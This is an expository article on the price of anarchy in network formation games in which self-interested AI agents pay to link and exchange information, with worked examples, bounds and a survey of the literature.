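# The price of anarchy when self-interested AI agents choose whom to share information with

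## Agents, links and the price of anarchy

Suppose several companies each run an AI agent that answers questions about houses. A mortgage lender's agent has recent sale prices. An insurer's agent has some of the same prices, along with records of which streets have flooded. Each company can pay to connect its agent to another company's, and nobody manages the network as a whole. The lender will weigh the fee for connecting to the insurer's agent against what its own agent would learn. It has no reason to count what the insurer's agent would learn over the same connection, so it may turn it down even if it would be worth the fee to the two companies together.

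The price of anarchy measures the value a group of agents loses when each acts in its own interest, by comparing the value they get with the most they could get from any network. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed it for systems in which noncooperative agents share a common resource. Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar (2015), in *Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents*, applied it to networks whose members form links to exchange information. They had phones, sensors and radios in mind, not language models, but their model requires only agents that hold information, benefit from more of it and use resources to form links.

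In that model an *agent* decides alone which links to form. A *link* connects two agents: the one that forms it pays, and both receive what the other has. The *linking cost*, c, can stand for money, energy or delay, as long as it is in the same units as the benefit. Information also travels along chains. If the lender links to the insurer and the insurer links to a surveyor, the lender gets the surveyor's information without paying for a second link. When every link costs the same, an agent's *payoff* is

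f(H) − c × (number of links it pays for),

where H is the amount of distinct information the agent ends up with, and f, the *benefit function*, turns that amount into value. Alaa and colleagues assume that f rises by less and less. The tenth report on a street is worth less than the first, even if it repeats nothing in the other nine.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In a *mixed equilibrium*, the agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. When a link needs the consent of both sides, two agents that would both benefit from a link can be in equilibrium without one, because neither can create it alone. For such cases, *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy for Network Formation* (Lichter, Griffin and Friesz, 2018) uses *pairwise stability*, which means that no agent wants to drop a link and no two agents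 both want to add a link between them.

*Social welfare* is the sum of all payoffs after linking costs are deducted. The price of anarchy is the highest possible social welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so 1 means no loss and 2 means that half the value is lost. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The two can differ greatly. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, where k users with the same start and destination choose between a line that costs 1 and a line that costs k. The users of each line split its cost equally. If everyone takes the cheap line, the group pays 1 in total and nobody wants to switch. If everyone takes the expensive line, each user pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone, so nobody has a reason to switch, even though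 the group is paying k times what it needs to. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is k.

An operator that sets the default connections can steer the agents to the best network that none of them will abandon, so the price of stability is the relevant measure. When no one can propose a network, as with rival companies that have no such operator, the relevant measure is the price of anarchy.

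Some papers invert the ratio. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. It defines the price of anarchy as the share of the best possible welfare achieved at equilibrium. The general worst case for first-price auctions, about 63%, corresponds to a price of anarchy of 1.58 with optimal welfare in the numerator.

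### Measuring what agents know

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of information. The entropy of a fact is how uncertain someone is about it before hearing it, and therefore how much they learn from hearing it. The answer to a yes-or-no question has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely, and zero if everyone can predict it.

Suppose the lender's agent knows the answers to four such questions, all unrelated, and the insurer's agent also knows four, two of which are the same as the lender's. Each agent has an entropy of 4 bits. Their *joint entropy*, which counts the overlap once, is 6 bits. Their *mutual information* is the overlap, 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 bits. A link would therefore give the lender 2 new bits, though the insurer holds 4. For larger groups, Alaa and colleagues measure total redundancy the same way, as the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy.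 If a third agent joins with a copy of the lender's four answers, the sum rises to 12 bits, the joint entropy stays at 6, and the redundancy is 6.

Entropy does not measure how important information is. A bit about flooding counts the same as a bit about the colour of the front door, and a model that uses entropy as the input to f has the same limitation.

*Redundant* information overlaps with what the receiver already has. *Independent* information has no overlap, so the amounts add up. *Synergistic* pieces of information are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) gives the textbook example of synergy, the exclusive-or function, whose outcome is 1 if two source bits differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine the outcome, though neither gives any information about it alone.

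Two agents' facts can include information they share, information only one of them has, and information available only by combining the facts. In another example from Williams and Beer, a fault is equally likely to be in any of three locations. One agent knows whether it is in the second location, and another knows whether it is in the third. Locating the fault takes about 1.58 bits. By Williams and Beer's measure, the agents share 0.58 bits, and each has a third of a bit that the other lacks. The remaining third of a bit is available only by combining their facts, because it takes both agents to know whether the fault is in the first location.

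Joint entropy cannot measure synergy of this kind. The two source bits in the exclusive-or example have an entropy of 1 each and a joint entropy of 2, the same as two unrelated bits. The synergy appears only when the bits are used to answer a particular question. Joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, so a payoff that depends on it through an f with shrinking increments can never value two pieces of information above the sum of their separate values. The model of Alaa and colleagues therefore covers redundant and independent information but not synergy.

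The word "complementary" has different meanings in different papers, and sometimes within the same paper. Alaa and colleagues introduce information as "complementary or redundant", where complementary only means not redundant. Later they describe information that adds up as free of complementarities, which is the strict sense of the word. Their abstract credits one result to "complementarities", although the proof concerns amounts that simply add up. Engineers who merge sensor data have a settled usage. In the classification that *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* takes from Durrant-Whyte, two cameras with different fields of view are complementary, though the information they provide is independent or close to it. A theorem about "complementary" information may therefore concern independent information or information that is complementary in the strict sense, and readers have to check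 the formula to see which.

### A game with two agents

The smallest case with all these elements is a game between two agents, A and B, that each hold 1 unit of information. Let f(x) = ln(1 + x), which Alaa and colleagues also use as an example. Without a link, each agent's benefit is f(1) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The benefit a link adds depends on how much the agents' information overlaps.

| Overlap | Joint entropy | Benefit to each agent with a link | Gain to each agent | Gain to both together |
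|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (independent) | 2 | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.811 |
| half a unit | 1.5 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| complete | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit adds less than the first for two reasons. Because f flattens out, the second unit is worth 0.405 even with no overlap, compared with 0.693 for the first. Overlap shrinks the gain further because less of the second unit is new.

When the information is independent and the linking cost c is 0.2, a link costs less than the 0.405 it brings, so one of the agents should pay for it. In one equilibrium A pays, and in another B does. Both paying with certainty is not an equilibrium, because either agent could drop its link and save 0.2 without losing anything. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent forms the link with a probability of about 0.51, so about a quarter of the time neither does, and about a quarter of the time both pay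 for the same information.

At c = 0.5, forming the link would cost either agent 0.5 but bring that agent only 0.405. Neither A nor B forms it, so the only equilibrium is the *empty network*, which has no links and a social welfare of 1.386. A planner would form the link because it brings the pair 0.811 for a cost of 0.5, which raises welfare to 1.697. The price of anarchy is 1.697 divided by 1.386, about 1.22. The price of stability is also about 1.22 because there is only one equilibrium, so advising the agents would not help.

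The cause is an *externality*, a gain or loss to others that an agent ignores when making a choice. A's link would give B 0.405, but A does not count that gain. If the two could split the fee, each would pay 0.25 and both would benefit, but the rules make one agent pay the whole fee. Alaa and colleagues state bounds on the price of anarchy for any number of agents, so those bounds must hold in this two-agent case.

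### Two assumptions and the evidence for them

The first assumption, *constant linking value*, is that each further piece of information is worth the same, whatever the agent already has. Alaa and colleagues attribute it to the earlier economic literature on network formation, and the main purpose of their paper is to replace it. Under this assumption, a link in the two-agent game would be worth 0.693 to each agent, whether B's information was entirely new to A or a copy of what A had.

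The second is *rational link formation*, in which each agent knows what a link would bring it and picks the links that give it the highest payoff. Alaa and colleagues keep a demanding form of this one. Every agent in their model knows everyone's payoffs and the joint entropy of every possible group of agents, which means seven numbers for three agents and more than a million for twenty. A real agent would usually have to guess how much of another agent's information is new to it before seeing any of that information. Alaa and colleagues leave agents that learn such things over time to future work.

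A proof can show what follows from these assumptions but not whether they hold for actual agents. Proving the theorem again with something other than a constant linking value shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Some proofs also need less rationality than they first seem to. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) points out that a bound on equilibria is meaningful only if the participants reach one, then identifies a class of proofs, called smoothness arguments, whose bounds also hold for the average outcome among agents that are still learning. Each learner only has to do about as well over time as the best single fixed choice would have done. For example, when users share roads or servers whose cost to each user rises linearly with the number of users, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the optimum, and the same bound applies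 to the learners.

A worst-case bound can also be correct but far from the typical loss. In the bidding markets that Trivedi and colleagues study, theory allows a loss of up to 37% of the best welfare, but losses were often much smaller in their simulations, built on a dataset of language models' answers to prompts. They attribute part of the gap to structure that the general theorem does not take into account. If a second bidder always values the prompt at half the expected top value or more, the guaranteed share of the best welfare rises from 63% to 82%. Lichter and colleagues, simulating networks that form by mutual consent, likewise found a price of anarchy that "tends to be rather low". Simulated agents follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, though, so a simulation does not settle how rational agents would choose.

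Experiments can address that question. The experimenter sets the payoffs, works out the equilibrium and observes what people or language models do, but the answer may depend on details that the theory leaves out. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language models set prices against each other. Agents that saw summaries of past play and answered with a distribution over prices, revised only at intervals, drifted towards the Nash equilibrium against agents of the same type. Agents that saw the rival's raw price history and named a single price could settle on prices above the competitive level. Those higher prices may be rational, since sellers who can sustain them profit, but they are far from the one-shot equilibrium that most bounds assume. Constant linking value is hard to test for a different reason. An experimenter who pays subjects by a formula has chosen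 f for them, so the experiment can show how they respond to f but not what f looks like outside the experiment. Learning that would require varying what an agent knows and measuring how much better it does its job.

Observing deployed agents avoids the artificial payoffs but gives up most of the control. A log of which agents query which others, and at what fee, records the links that exist but not what the agents would have earned with different links. The numerator of the price of anarchy is the welfare of the optimal network, which may never have existed. A researcher also cannot tell from a single network whether it is the best equilibrium, the worst, or not an equilibrium at all. Logs can still provide evidence against an assumption. If an agent keeps paying for a feed that duplicates what it already has, either it is not choosing rationally or it gets something from the feed besides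 new information, such as a way to check its first source.

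## Proofs that assume every piece of information is worth the same

Constant linking value means that the tenth report on a street is worth as much to an agent as the first. This assumption makes payoffs easy to add up, and the best-known results about networks of self-interested agents come from three models that use it. The models differ in who has to agree to a link, who bears its cost and whether distance matters. The price of anarchy depends on those details and on the linking cost, and it can be 1 or nearly as large as the number of agents.

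### Three models of link formation

Jackson and Wolinsky introduced the *connections model* in 1996. A link needs the consent of both agents, and each of them pays c for it. Information loses value on the way. As *The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model* (2011) sets out the model, an agent's payoff is

(sum of δ^d over all other agents) − c × (number of its links),

where d is the number of links on the shortest path to the other agent and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The effect is roughly as if each link failed with probability 1 − δ.

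When c is below δ − δ², the efficient network links every pair, because a direct link raises the value of the other agent's information from at most δ² to δ. When c is between δ − δ² and δ + (n − 2)δ²/2, where n is the number of agents, the efficient network is a *star*, in which one central agent is linked to all the others. A star connects everyone with as few links as possible and keeps every pair within two steps. When c is higher than that, the efficient network has no links.

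The complete network is also the stable one at the lowest costs, and the star is stable until c reaches δ. Above δ, each link costs the centre more than the outer agent's information is worth to it, so the centre drops the link without considering what the outer agents were learning from each other through the centre.

With ten agents, δ = 0.8, c = 1, and each agent's own information worth 1 to it, the star has a social welfare of 52.5 but is not stable. The empty network is stable and has a welfare of 10, so the price of anarchy is 5.2. A ring of ten is also pairwise stable, with a welfare of 40.5. An agent that cut a link in the ring would lose 1.59 in value to save 1, and no additional link would bring either agent it joined more than 0.93.

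Bala and Goyal's *two-way flow model*, from 2000, needs no consent. One agent pays for the link, both receive the information, and it keeps its full value over any distance. If each agent holds 1 unit, the payoff is

(number of agents it can reach, itself included) − c × (number of links it pays for).

This is the payoff of Alaa and colleagues with no overlap and a benefit function that never flattens. The efficient network is a *tree*, which connects everyone with no spare links, when c is below n, and the empty network when c is above n.

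In the *network creation game*, which Fabrikant and four coauthors published in 2003, agents minimise a cost:

c × (number of links it pays for) + (sum of its distances to all other agents).

Again, one agent pays for each link and doesn't need the other's consent. But every agent has to be able to reach every other, because being cut off from even one counts as an infinite cost. The price of anarchy in this game is therefore the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and 1 still means no loss.

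*Inequality and Network Formation Games* (Johnson and D'Souza, 2018) summarises which networks are efficient and which are stable. When c is below 1, the complete network is efficient and is the only equilibrium. When c is between 1 and 2, the complete network is still efficient, but the star is an equilibrium. When c is at least 2, the star is efficient and is an equilibrium, though not the only one.

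Johnson and D'Souza call the star the only equilibrium in that middle range, but a ring of five agents, each paying for one link, is also an equilibrium, since a further link would cost its buyer at least 1 and save it only one step. The error has little effect on the price of anarchy. When c is between 1 and 2, two agents three steps apart would always gain from a link, so every equilibrium keeps all pairs within two steps. The star is the worst of these networks, and it costs at most a third more than the complete network.

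### Two causes of loss

In the two-way flow model, if n agents each hold 1 unit of information, a tree gives everyone n units with n − 1 links, so social welfare is n² − (n − 1)c. The welfare of the empty network is n.

When c is below 1, even an isolated agent's single unit of information is worth more than the link needed to reach it, so no agent leaves another out of reach. Agents also don't form redundant links. Leaving aside mixed equilibria like the one in the two-agent game, every equilibrium is therefore a tree and the price of anarchy is 1.

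Once c passes 1, the empty network becomes an equilibrium, because an agent that links to an isolated peer pays more than 1 for 1 unit. No equilibrium can be worse than this one, since any agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by forming no links. The price of anarchy is therefore

[n² − (n − 1)c] / n = n − (n − 1)c/n.

As c falls towards 1, this approaches n − 1 + 1/n, which is 9.1 for ten agents.

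| Linking cost, ten agents | Highest welfare | Welfare of worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 90.9 | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 14.5 | 10 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, the agents fail to coordinate. A star in which the outer agents pay for the links is also an equilibrium for any c up to n − 1, since each outer agent pays c and gets n − 1 new units. If the centre paid, it would drop the links, because each brings it only 1 unit. The best possible network is therefore stable, but no agent gains by being the first to add links to the empty network.

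How hard the trap is to escape depends on c, the cost of a link. At c = 1.01, the agent that buys the first link loses only 0.01. A third agent can then get 2 units for 1.01, a fourth can get 3, and so on, so one mistaken purchase would be enough to start the whole star forming. At c = 5, a newcomer gains only by joining a cluster of six or more, so several agents would have to take a loss together. The price of anarchy is higher at c = 1.01, even though the trap is easier to escape there.

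At c = 9.5, the loss comes from the same externality as in the two-agent game. No link can bring its buyer more than 9 units, so nobody forms one and the empty network is the only equilibrium. But the last agent to join a star would get 9 units and give 1 unit to each of the nine agents already there, for a total of 18. The planner would weigh all 18 units against the 9.5, while the agent weighs only its own 9.

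An operator can fix the coordination failure by making the star the default. At c = 9.5, however, the outer agents would cancel their links, but changing who pays would help. If all ten agents split the star's total cost of 85.5 equally, each pays 8.55 for 9 new units and has a net gain.

The externality causes a loss by itself only when c is above n − 1, and there the price of anarchy stays below 2 (at most 1.9 for ten agents). Any larger loss in this model comes from a failure to coordinate. Overlap between the agents' information would change the thresholds.

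A similar split appears in the network creation game. In *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games*, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2009) point out that a Nash equilibrium combines the effects of selfishness and lack of coordination. Selfishness can be isolated by studying *strong* Nash equilibria, in which no group of agents can change its choices together so that every member gains. They report a proof that these equilibria cost at most twice the optimum. However, they regard this test as extremely restrictive because it lets groups redesign the entire network at once. Their own analysis lets groups change only one link at a time and split its price in any way. They prove that the price of anarchy then grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n.

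### Bounds for the network creation game

For ordinary Nash equilibria in the network creation game, the price of anarchy grows no faster than √c, where c is the price of a link. Fabrikant and coauthors proved this bound in 2003. Suppose two agents are ten steps apart. If one buys a link to the other, it gets 9 steps closer to that agent and 7, 5, 3 and 1 steps closer to the next four agents back along the path, for a total saving of 25. In general, the saving is about a quarter of the distance squared. At equilibrium it cannot exceed c, so no two agents are more than about 2√c apart. *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links* (Àlvarez and Messegué, 2019) explains that the price of anarchy is at most the largest distance in the network plus 1, which gives the √c bound.

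Later proofs use the fact that an agent that buys a link also gets closer to everyone near its new contact. If many agents are clustered around a distant one, linking to it reduces the buyer's distances by more than the linking cost, so no agent can be far from a large cluster in an equilibrium. Demaine and colleagues showed in earlier work that the price of anarchy is at most 2^O(√log n) for every linking cost, by counting how fast an agent's neighbourhood must grow with each step outwards. This bound grows more slowly than any power of n. If the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the bound would be 16 for 65,536 agents and 32 for about 33 million.

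The same work gave a constant bound, independent of the number of agents, when c is below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above 0. This led Demaine and coauthors to conjecture that the price of anarchy is constant at every linking cost.

High linking costs require a different argument. Fabrikant and coauthors had proved that an equilibrium costs at most five times the optimum if it is a tree, so later papers tried to show that every equilibrium is a tree when links are expensive enough. They lowered the cost above which this is proven from n^(3/2) to 12n log n, then to 273n, 65n, 17n and about 4n. According to Schlegel's 2026 survey, the best threshold is now 2n, from Dippel and Vetta's *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (2024). Àlvarez and Messegué proved a constant bound at still lower costs, anywhere above n(1 + ε). Their proof allows equilibria with cycles but limits the size of the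 parts of the network that contain them.

The remaining case is a linking cost close to n. If c equals n, a link is worth buying if it shortens the buyer's average distance to the others by about one step, which is an ordinary price. Nobody knows whether equilibria in this range can have a cost ratio that grows with n.

In September 2026, *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game is not constant* (Schlegel, 2026) disproved a closely related conjecture. It studies a version of the game in which each agent cares only about its distance to the farthest agent, as it might if it had to wait for the slowest reply. At c = 1, the price of anarchy grows without limit, at about the rate that the known upper bound allows. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the results and the proofs, and Schlegel verified them.

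The proof builds a network in which each agent corresponds to one or two strings of symbols, and agents with no symbols in common are far apart. It starts with an ordinary network of strings and adds an agent in the middle of every link. Each added agent pays for the links on both sides of it. Every agent in the resulting network is exactly R steps from its farthest peer.

An agent that pays for no links cannot gain by buying one. The alphabet is so large that some other agent always shares no symbols with the buyer or its new contacts, and this agent remains at least R − 1 steps away. The purchase therefore saves at most 1 step and costs at least 1. The agents that already pay for two links cannot gain by rearranging them either. The network costs more than R/3 times as much as a star, and using longer strings makes R as large as one likes.

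However, the networks have to be very large. By Schlegel's formulas, the smallest one has 59,280 agents and costs about 3.3 times as much as a star. The next has about 120 million agents and costs about 6 times as much. The construction disproves a constant bound, but it doesn't show that a network of a few hundred agents would lose much efficiency.

It also does not settle the original conjecture. Dividing all costs in Fabrikant's game by n turns the sum of distances into an average, and an agent can lower its average distance without getting any closer to the farthest agent. Schlegel calls the original game, with c proportional to n, the most important open problem. The large batch of proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 does not appear to have resolved it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and none of their titles concerns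 network creation games.

Changing the rules can matter more than the remaining gap. Demaine and colleagues report that when a link needs consent and the two ends split its price, the price of anarchy is of the order of √c or n/√c, whichever is smaller. It is largest at c = n, where it grows like √n. An agent that would gain a great deal from a link can no longer just pay for it, because the agent at the other end has to gain too. The price of anarchy can also grow like a power of n, even when one agent pays, if some links are impossible, as they would be between companies whose contracts forbid them.

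*The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model* shows that requiring consent has a similar effect when links can fail. After the agents build their network, an adversary deletes one link, and each agent's cost includes the number of peers it expects to lose. If one agent can form a link alone, the price of anarchy is at most about 15 when the adversary picks a link at random and about 9 when it picks a link whose loss separates the most pairs of agents. If links need consent and cost more than 2, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to n with the second adversary.

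The price of anarchy measures total cost, so a low value doesn't show how that cost is divided among agents. In Fabrikant's game, a star has the same total cost whether the centre or the outer agents pay for the links. Johnson and D'Souza prove that, for a fixed c of at least 1 and a large number of agents, the highest cost to any agent in an equilibrium is at most 2 or (1 + c)/2 times the lowest, whichever is larger. At c = 9, a centre that pays for every link bears about five times the cost of an outer agent, even though the network's total cost is as low as possible.

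The bounds in this literature are small partly because the models require every agent to reach every other. This requirement rules out the empty network, which caused the ninefold loss in the two-way flow model. The two-way flow model is a better fit for agents that can do their jobs without their peers, if less well, and the constant bounds for Fabrikant's game do not apply to them.

### When agents pass up small gains

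A Nash equilibrium requires agents to take every gain, however small. *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems* (Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004) relaxes this requirement by using the *ε-equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own choice. When ε = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

Christin and colleagues model a network in which agents hold items that others request. Each link an agent maintains lowers its utility by m, and each step that a requested item travels lowers it by l. Requests are spread evenly over n agents, so a link that brings one peer one step closer raises utility by l/n on average, before subtracting m. The complete network is the only equilibrium when m is below l/n, and the star is an equilibrium when m is above l/n. But if m is within ε of l/n, the researchers conclude that "any network topology constitutes an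 ε-equilibrium".

The derivation covers only the addition or removal of one link in complete and star networks, and the claim fails for some other networks. In a line of four agents, a link between the two ends saves its buyer two steps, worth 2l/n, and costs about l/n. The buyer therefore gains about l/n, which can be far more than ε. The claim holds for networks in which every pair is within two steps, if agents change one link at a time and ignore the cost of forwarding other agents' requests. In a large group, almost all possible networks meet this distance condition, so near the threshold the model predicts almost nothing about which links will form.

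The loss can be predictable even when the network's shape is not. Fabrikant's game has the same kind of threshold at c = 1, where any network that links every pair of agents within two steps is an equilibrium, even for agents that take every gain. The most expensive of these networks costs at most a third more than the cheapest.

In the two-way flow model, when c is near 1, small departures from perfect rationality can decide whether agents reach the best outcome or the worst. At c = 0.99, ten agents that take every gain will connect, and the price of anarchy is 1. But an agent in the empty network could gain at most 0.09, by linking to all nine others. If agents ignore gains below 0.1, the empty network survives and the price of anarchy is 9.1. Tolerating a small loss can help, however. At c = 1.05, an agent that does not mind losing 0.05 might form the first link, after which the others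 have good reason to join.

Exact ties cause similar jumps. Distances are whole numbers, so a whole-number linking cost can leave agents indifferent between buying a link or not. In Fabrikant's game, the price of anarchy approaches 1 as the number of agents grows for any fixed c above 2 that is not a whole number, but it stays above 1 for whole numbers. Schlegel's equilibrium also depends on a tie. If c falls to 0.99, an agent that pays for no links can gain 0.01 by buying one, and the equilibrium breaks down unless agents ignore gains that small.

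Christin and colleagues address the objection that software is likely to optimise more exactly than people do, using the rules by which computers share internet capacity as an example. Each sender could get more capacity by raising its transmission rate faster than the standard rules allow. At the Nash equilibrium, every sender would do so without limit and the network would probably collapse, yet most senders keep the default settings. Christin and colleagues calculate that, among n senders, one that raises its rate parameter from the default of 1 to 1 + K gains at most K/n of the total capacity, so for large n the default is an ε-equilibrium with a small ε.

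ε is small only relative to the whole network. With 1,000 senders, one that doubles its parameter raises its share of the capacity from 0.1% to almost 0.2%, which nearly doubles its own traffic. The difficulty of changing the software, which Christin and colleagues also mention, is a better explanation than indifference for why a sender would forgo that gain. Tolerance in a network of information-sharing agents should likewise be compared with each agent's own payoff. In the empty network at c = 0.99, the 0.09 that an agent forgoes is 9% of its payoff.

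Agents may also miss gains because they cannot find them. An agent with 100 possible contacts has 2^100 sets of links to choose from. König, Battiston and Schweitzer (2008), in *Modeling Evolving Innovation Networks*, consider it infeasible to compute a firm's optimal connections in a network of more than about 100 firms when each must account for the others' strategies. In laboratory experiments, people often fail to reach the networks these models predict, even in groups small enough for the calculation.

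## Proofs for overlapping information with equal linking costs

Alaa and colleagues keep the rules of the two-way flow model, so information still passes along chains of links without loss, but they replace the constant value of linking with a benefit f(H), which counts overlapping information only once. Having no information is worth nothing, so f(0) = 0. All agents choose their links at the same time, knowing what information each agent holds.

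Alaa and colleagues call this the first model of network formation in which the value of information depends on what an agent already has. De Jaegher and Kamphorst (2008) had modeled part of this dependence in *Network formation with decreasing marginal benefits of information*. In their model, each additional unit of information benefits an agent less, just as someone buying a used car will pay less for a second evaluation than for the first. They mention that overlap would make further contacts worth even less, but each agent in their model holds one separate unit.

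When everyone's information overlaps in the same way, joint entropy adds little to that approach. Suppose ten agents hold 1 unit each and half of each unit is common to all ten. Any k of them together hold 0.5 + 0.5k units. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), reaching all k is worth ln(1.5 + 0.5k), which is another function of k that grows more slowly as k increases. Joint entropy matters more when overlap varies from pair to pair, because an agent then has to choose which peers to reach as well as how many.

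### Two thresholds and three regions

An agent gains the most from a peer's information when it has little other information, and the least when it already has all the rest. This gives two thresholds for the linking cost.

Suppose a surveyor's agent holds information that would be worth more than c even to an agent that knew everything the others know. It is then worth more than c to every other agent too. Anyone cut off from the surveyor would gain by linking to it, so no equilibrium leaves anyone out. The lower threshold is therefore the value of the most indispensable agent's information to someone who has all the rest:

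lower threshold = f(H of all agents) − f(smallest H of all agents but one).

The upper threshold depends on the agent that starts with the least, because it has the most to gain. The best link it could possibly buy is one that brings it everything the group knows:

upper threshold = f(H of all agents) − f(smallest H of a single agent).

If c is higher than this, no agent will pay for a link, whatever the others do.

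Alaa and colleagues thus divide linking costs into a *connected region* below the lower threshold, an *isolated region* above the upper one, and a *mixed region* between the two. "Middle region" is a safer name for the last, because the region has no particular connection with mixed equilibria.

If ten agents each hold 1 independent unit of information and f(x) = ln(1 + x), the lower threshold is ln 11 − ln 10 ≈ 0.095 and the upper threshold is ln 11 − ln 2 ≈ 1.705. If half of each unit is common to all agents, the thresholds fall to 0.080 and 1.179. If all ten agents hold the same unit, links have no value and both thresholds are 0.

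The lower threshold is conservative: with independent units, every *pure equilibrium* (one in which nobody chooses at random) connects all ten agents until c reaches 0.405, more than four times the threshold. If the network were in two or more pieces, an agent in the smallest piece could at least double its information with one link. Under this f, doubling is worth at least ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.405.

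Overlap does not always discourage linking. Alaa and colleagues give an example where three agents hold 5, 4 and 4 units, and the first agent's information is independent of the others'. If the other two have nothing in common, the thresholds are 0.44 and 1.03. If those two hold the same 4 units, both thresholds are 0.69, so the middle region disappears. The upper threshold falls because there is less to learn in total. The lower one rises because the two agents learn nothing from each other, which makes the first agent's information worth more to them.

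In the middle region, overlap can also split a network into separate groups that each know nearly everything. Suppose two agents have the same sale prices and two others have the same flood records. If each agent with prices links to a different agent with flood records, both pairs know everything, and no agent would pay to connect them. Alaa and colleagues list conditions under which such a division can be an equilibrium, but the conditions only cover adding or dropping a link, not switching one. If the second pair also had an extra fact worth less than c, the agent paying for the first pair's link would not buy a second link to get it. But it would move its existing link to the second pair, because that costs nothing extra. Some divisions that meet the conditions are therefore not equilibria.

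### Who pays in a strict equilibrium

As in the two-way flow model, a pure equilibrium has no spare links, but many different networks can be equilibria. When c is below 0.095, ten agents with independent units can be in equilibrium in a line, a star or any other tree, regardless of which agent forms each link.

To narrow the possibilities, Alaa and colleagues look at *strict equilibria*, in which any agent that changed its own choice would be worse off. Suppose A pays for a link to B. A third agent, C, can't also pay for a link to B, because C could link to A instead for the same price and get the same information. For the same reason, C can't pay for a link to A. And B can't pay for a link to C, because A could then link to C instead of B and be no worse off. So A must pay for a link to every other agent in its group. Each group in a strict equilibrium is therefore either a star whose centre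 pays for every link or a single isolated agent.

The same shape appears when each unit of information has the same value. Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, found that the empty network and the centre-paid star are the only strict equilibria, according to the summary in *(Non-)Existence and Scope of Nash Networks* (Haller, Kamphorst and Sarangi, 2005). If each unit is worth 1, the centre keeps paying until c reaches 1, because the tenth unit is worth as much as the second. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), the tenth unit adds only 0.095, so the centre of a ten-agent star stops paying once c reaches 0.095. The empty network becomes a strict equilibrium only when c exceeds 0.405, and no strict equilibrium exists between those two costs.

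The star in which the outer agents pay remains an equilibrium at much higher linking costs. Each outer agent pays c to go from 1 unit to 10, so this star is an equilibrium up to c = 1.705. The only reason it is not strict is that an outer agent could do equally well by linking to another outer agent instead of the centre.

That tie depends on agents relaying information without loss. If information loses some of its value at each step, a link to the centre is better than a link to an outer agent, and the outer-paid star can be a strict equilibrium. Hojman and Szeidl (2008) show in *Core and periphery in networks* that when benefits flatten and information decays with distance, the outer-paid star is the only equilibrium, and the centre earns more than everyone else while paying for no links.

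De Jaegher and Kamphorst point out that this result needs a large population. If information travels at most three steps, and an agent that already has 4 units of information would not buy a link that doubled them, the proof requires more than 16 million agents. Their own model has no minimum population and no limit on how far information can travel. In it, the outer-paid star remains stable, but other networks can also be strict equilibria, especially those in which the agents are far apart. Agents in such networks have less information, so a further unit is worth more to them.

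Who pays for links therefore reverses depending on whether information is lost when agents relay it. An agent that summarises what it passes on, as a language model might, loses some information at each step, so the models with decay suit it better. In those models, the outer agents usually have the stronger reason to pay.

### A bound for every linking cost

Alaa and colleagues bound the price of anarchy in the middle region in two steps. No network can give an agent more than the benefit of everything the group knows, so the highest possible social welfare is at most n × f(H of all agents), where n is the number of agents. And no equilibrium can give an agent less than the benefit of its own information, because it can always refuse to pay for links. Therefore

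price of anarchy ≤ n × f(H of all agents) / (sum of f(H of each agent)).

Neither step requires c to be in the middle region, and the second also applies to agents that choose at random. The bound therefore holds at every linking cost and for mixed equilibria, which is more than Alaa and colleagues state.

For ten agents with 1 independent unit each and f(x) = ln(1 + x), the bound is ln 11 / ln 2, or 3.46. When half of each unit is common to all, the group has 5.5 distinct units and the bound falls to 2.70. With complete overlap, the bound is 1. If benefit is proportional to information and nothing overlaps, the bound is 10. Diminishing returns and overlap both lower the bound because they reduce what the group's combined information is worth relative to what each agent has at the start.

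The bound ignores linking costs, so the true price of anarchy is lower. For ten agents, it can be calculated exactly from the model's definitions. Counting only pure equilibria, the results are:

| Linking cost | No overlap (10 units in total) | Half of each unit common (5.5 units in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.81 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.51 | 1 |
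| 1.75 | 1.19 | 1 |
| Bound at any cost | 3.46 | 2.70 |

The highest value across all linking costs is 2.93 without overlap and 2.41 with it, so the bounds are 12% to 18% too high. Most of the loss comes from the same failure to coordinate as in the two-way flow model. At c = 0.5, everyone would be better off in a star, but an agent in the empty network would lose by forming a first link, which costs 0.5 and brings it at most 0.405.

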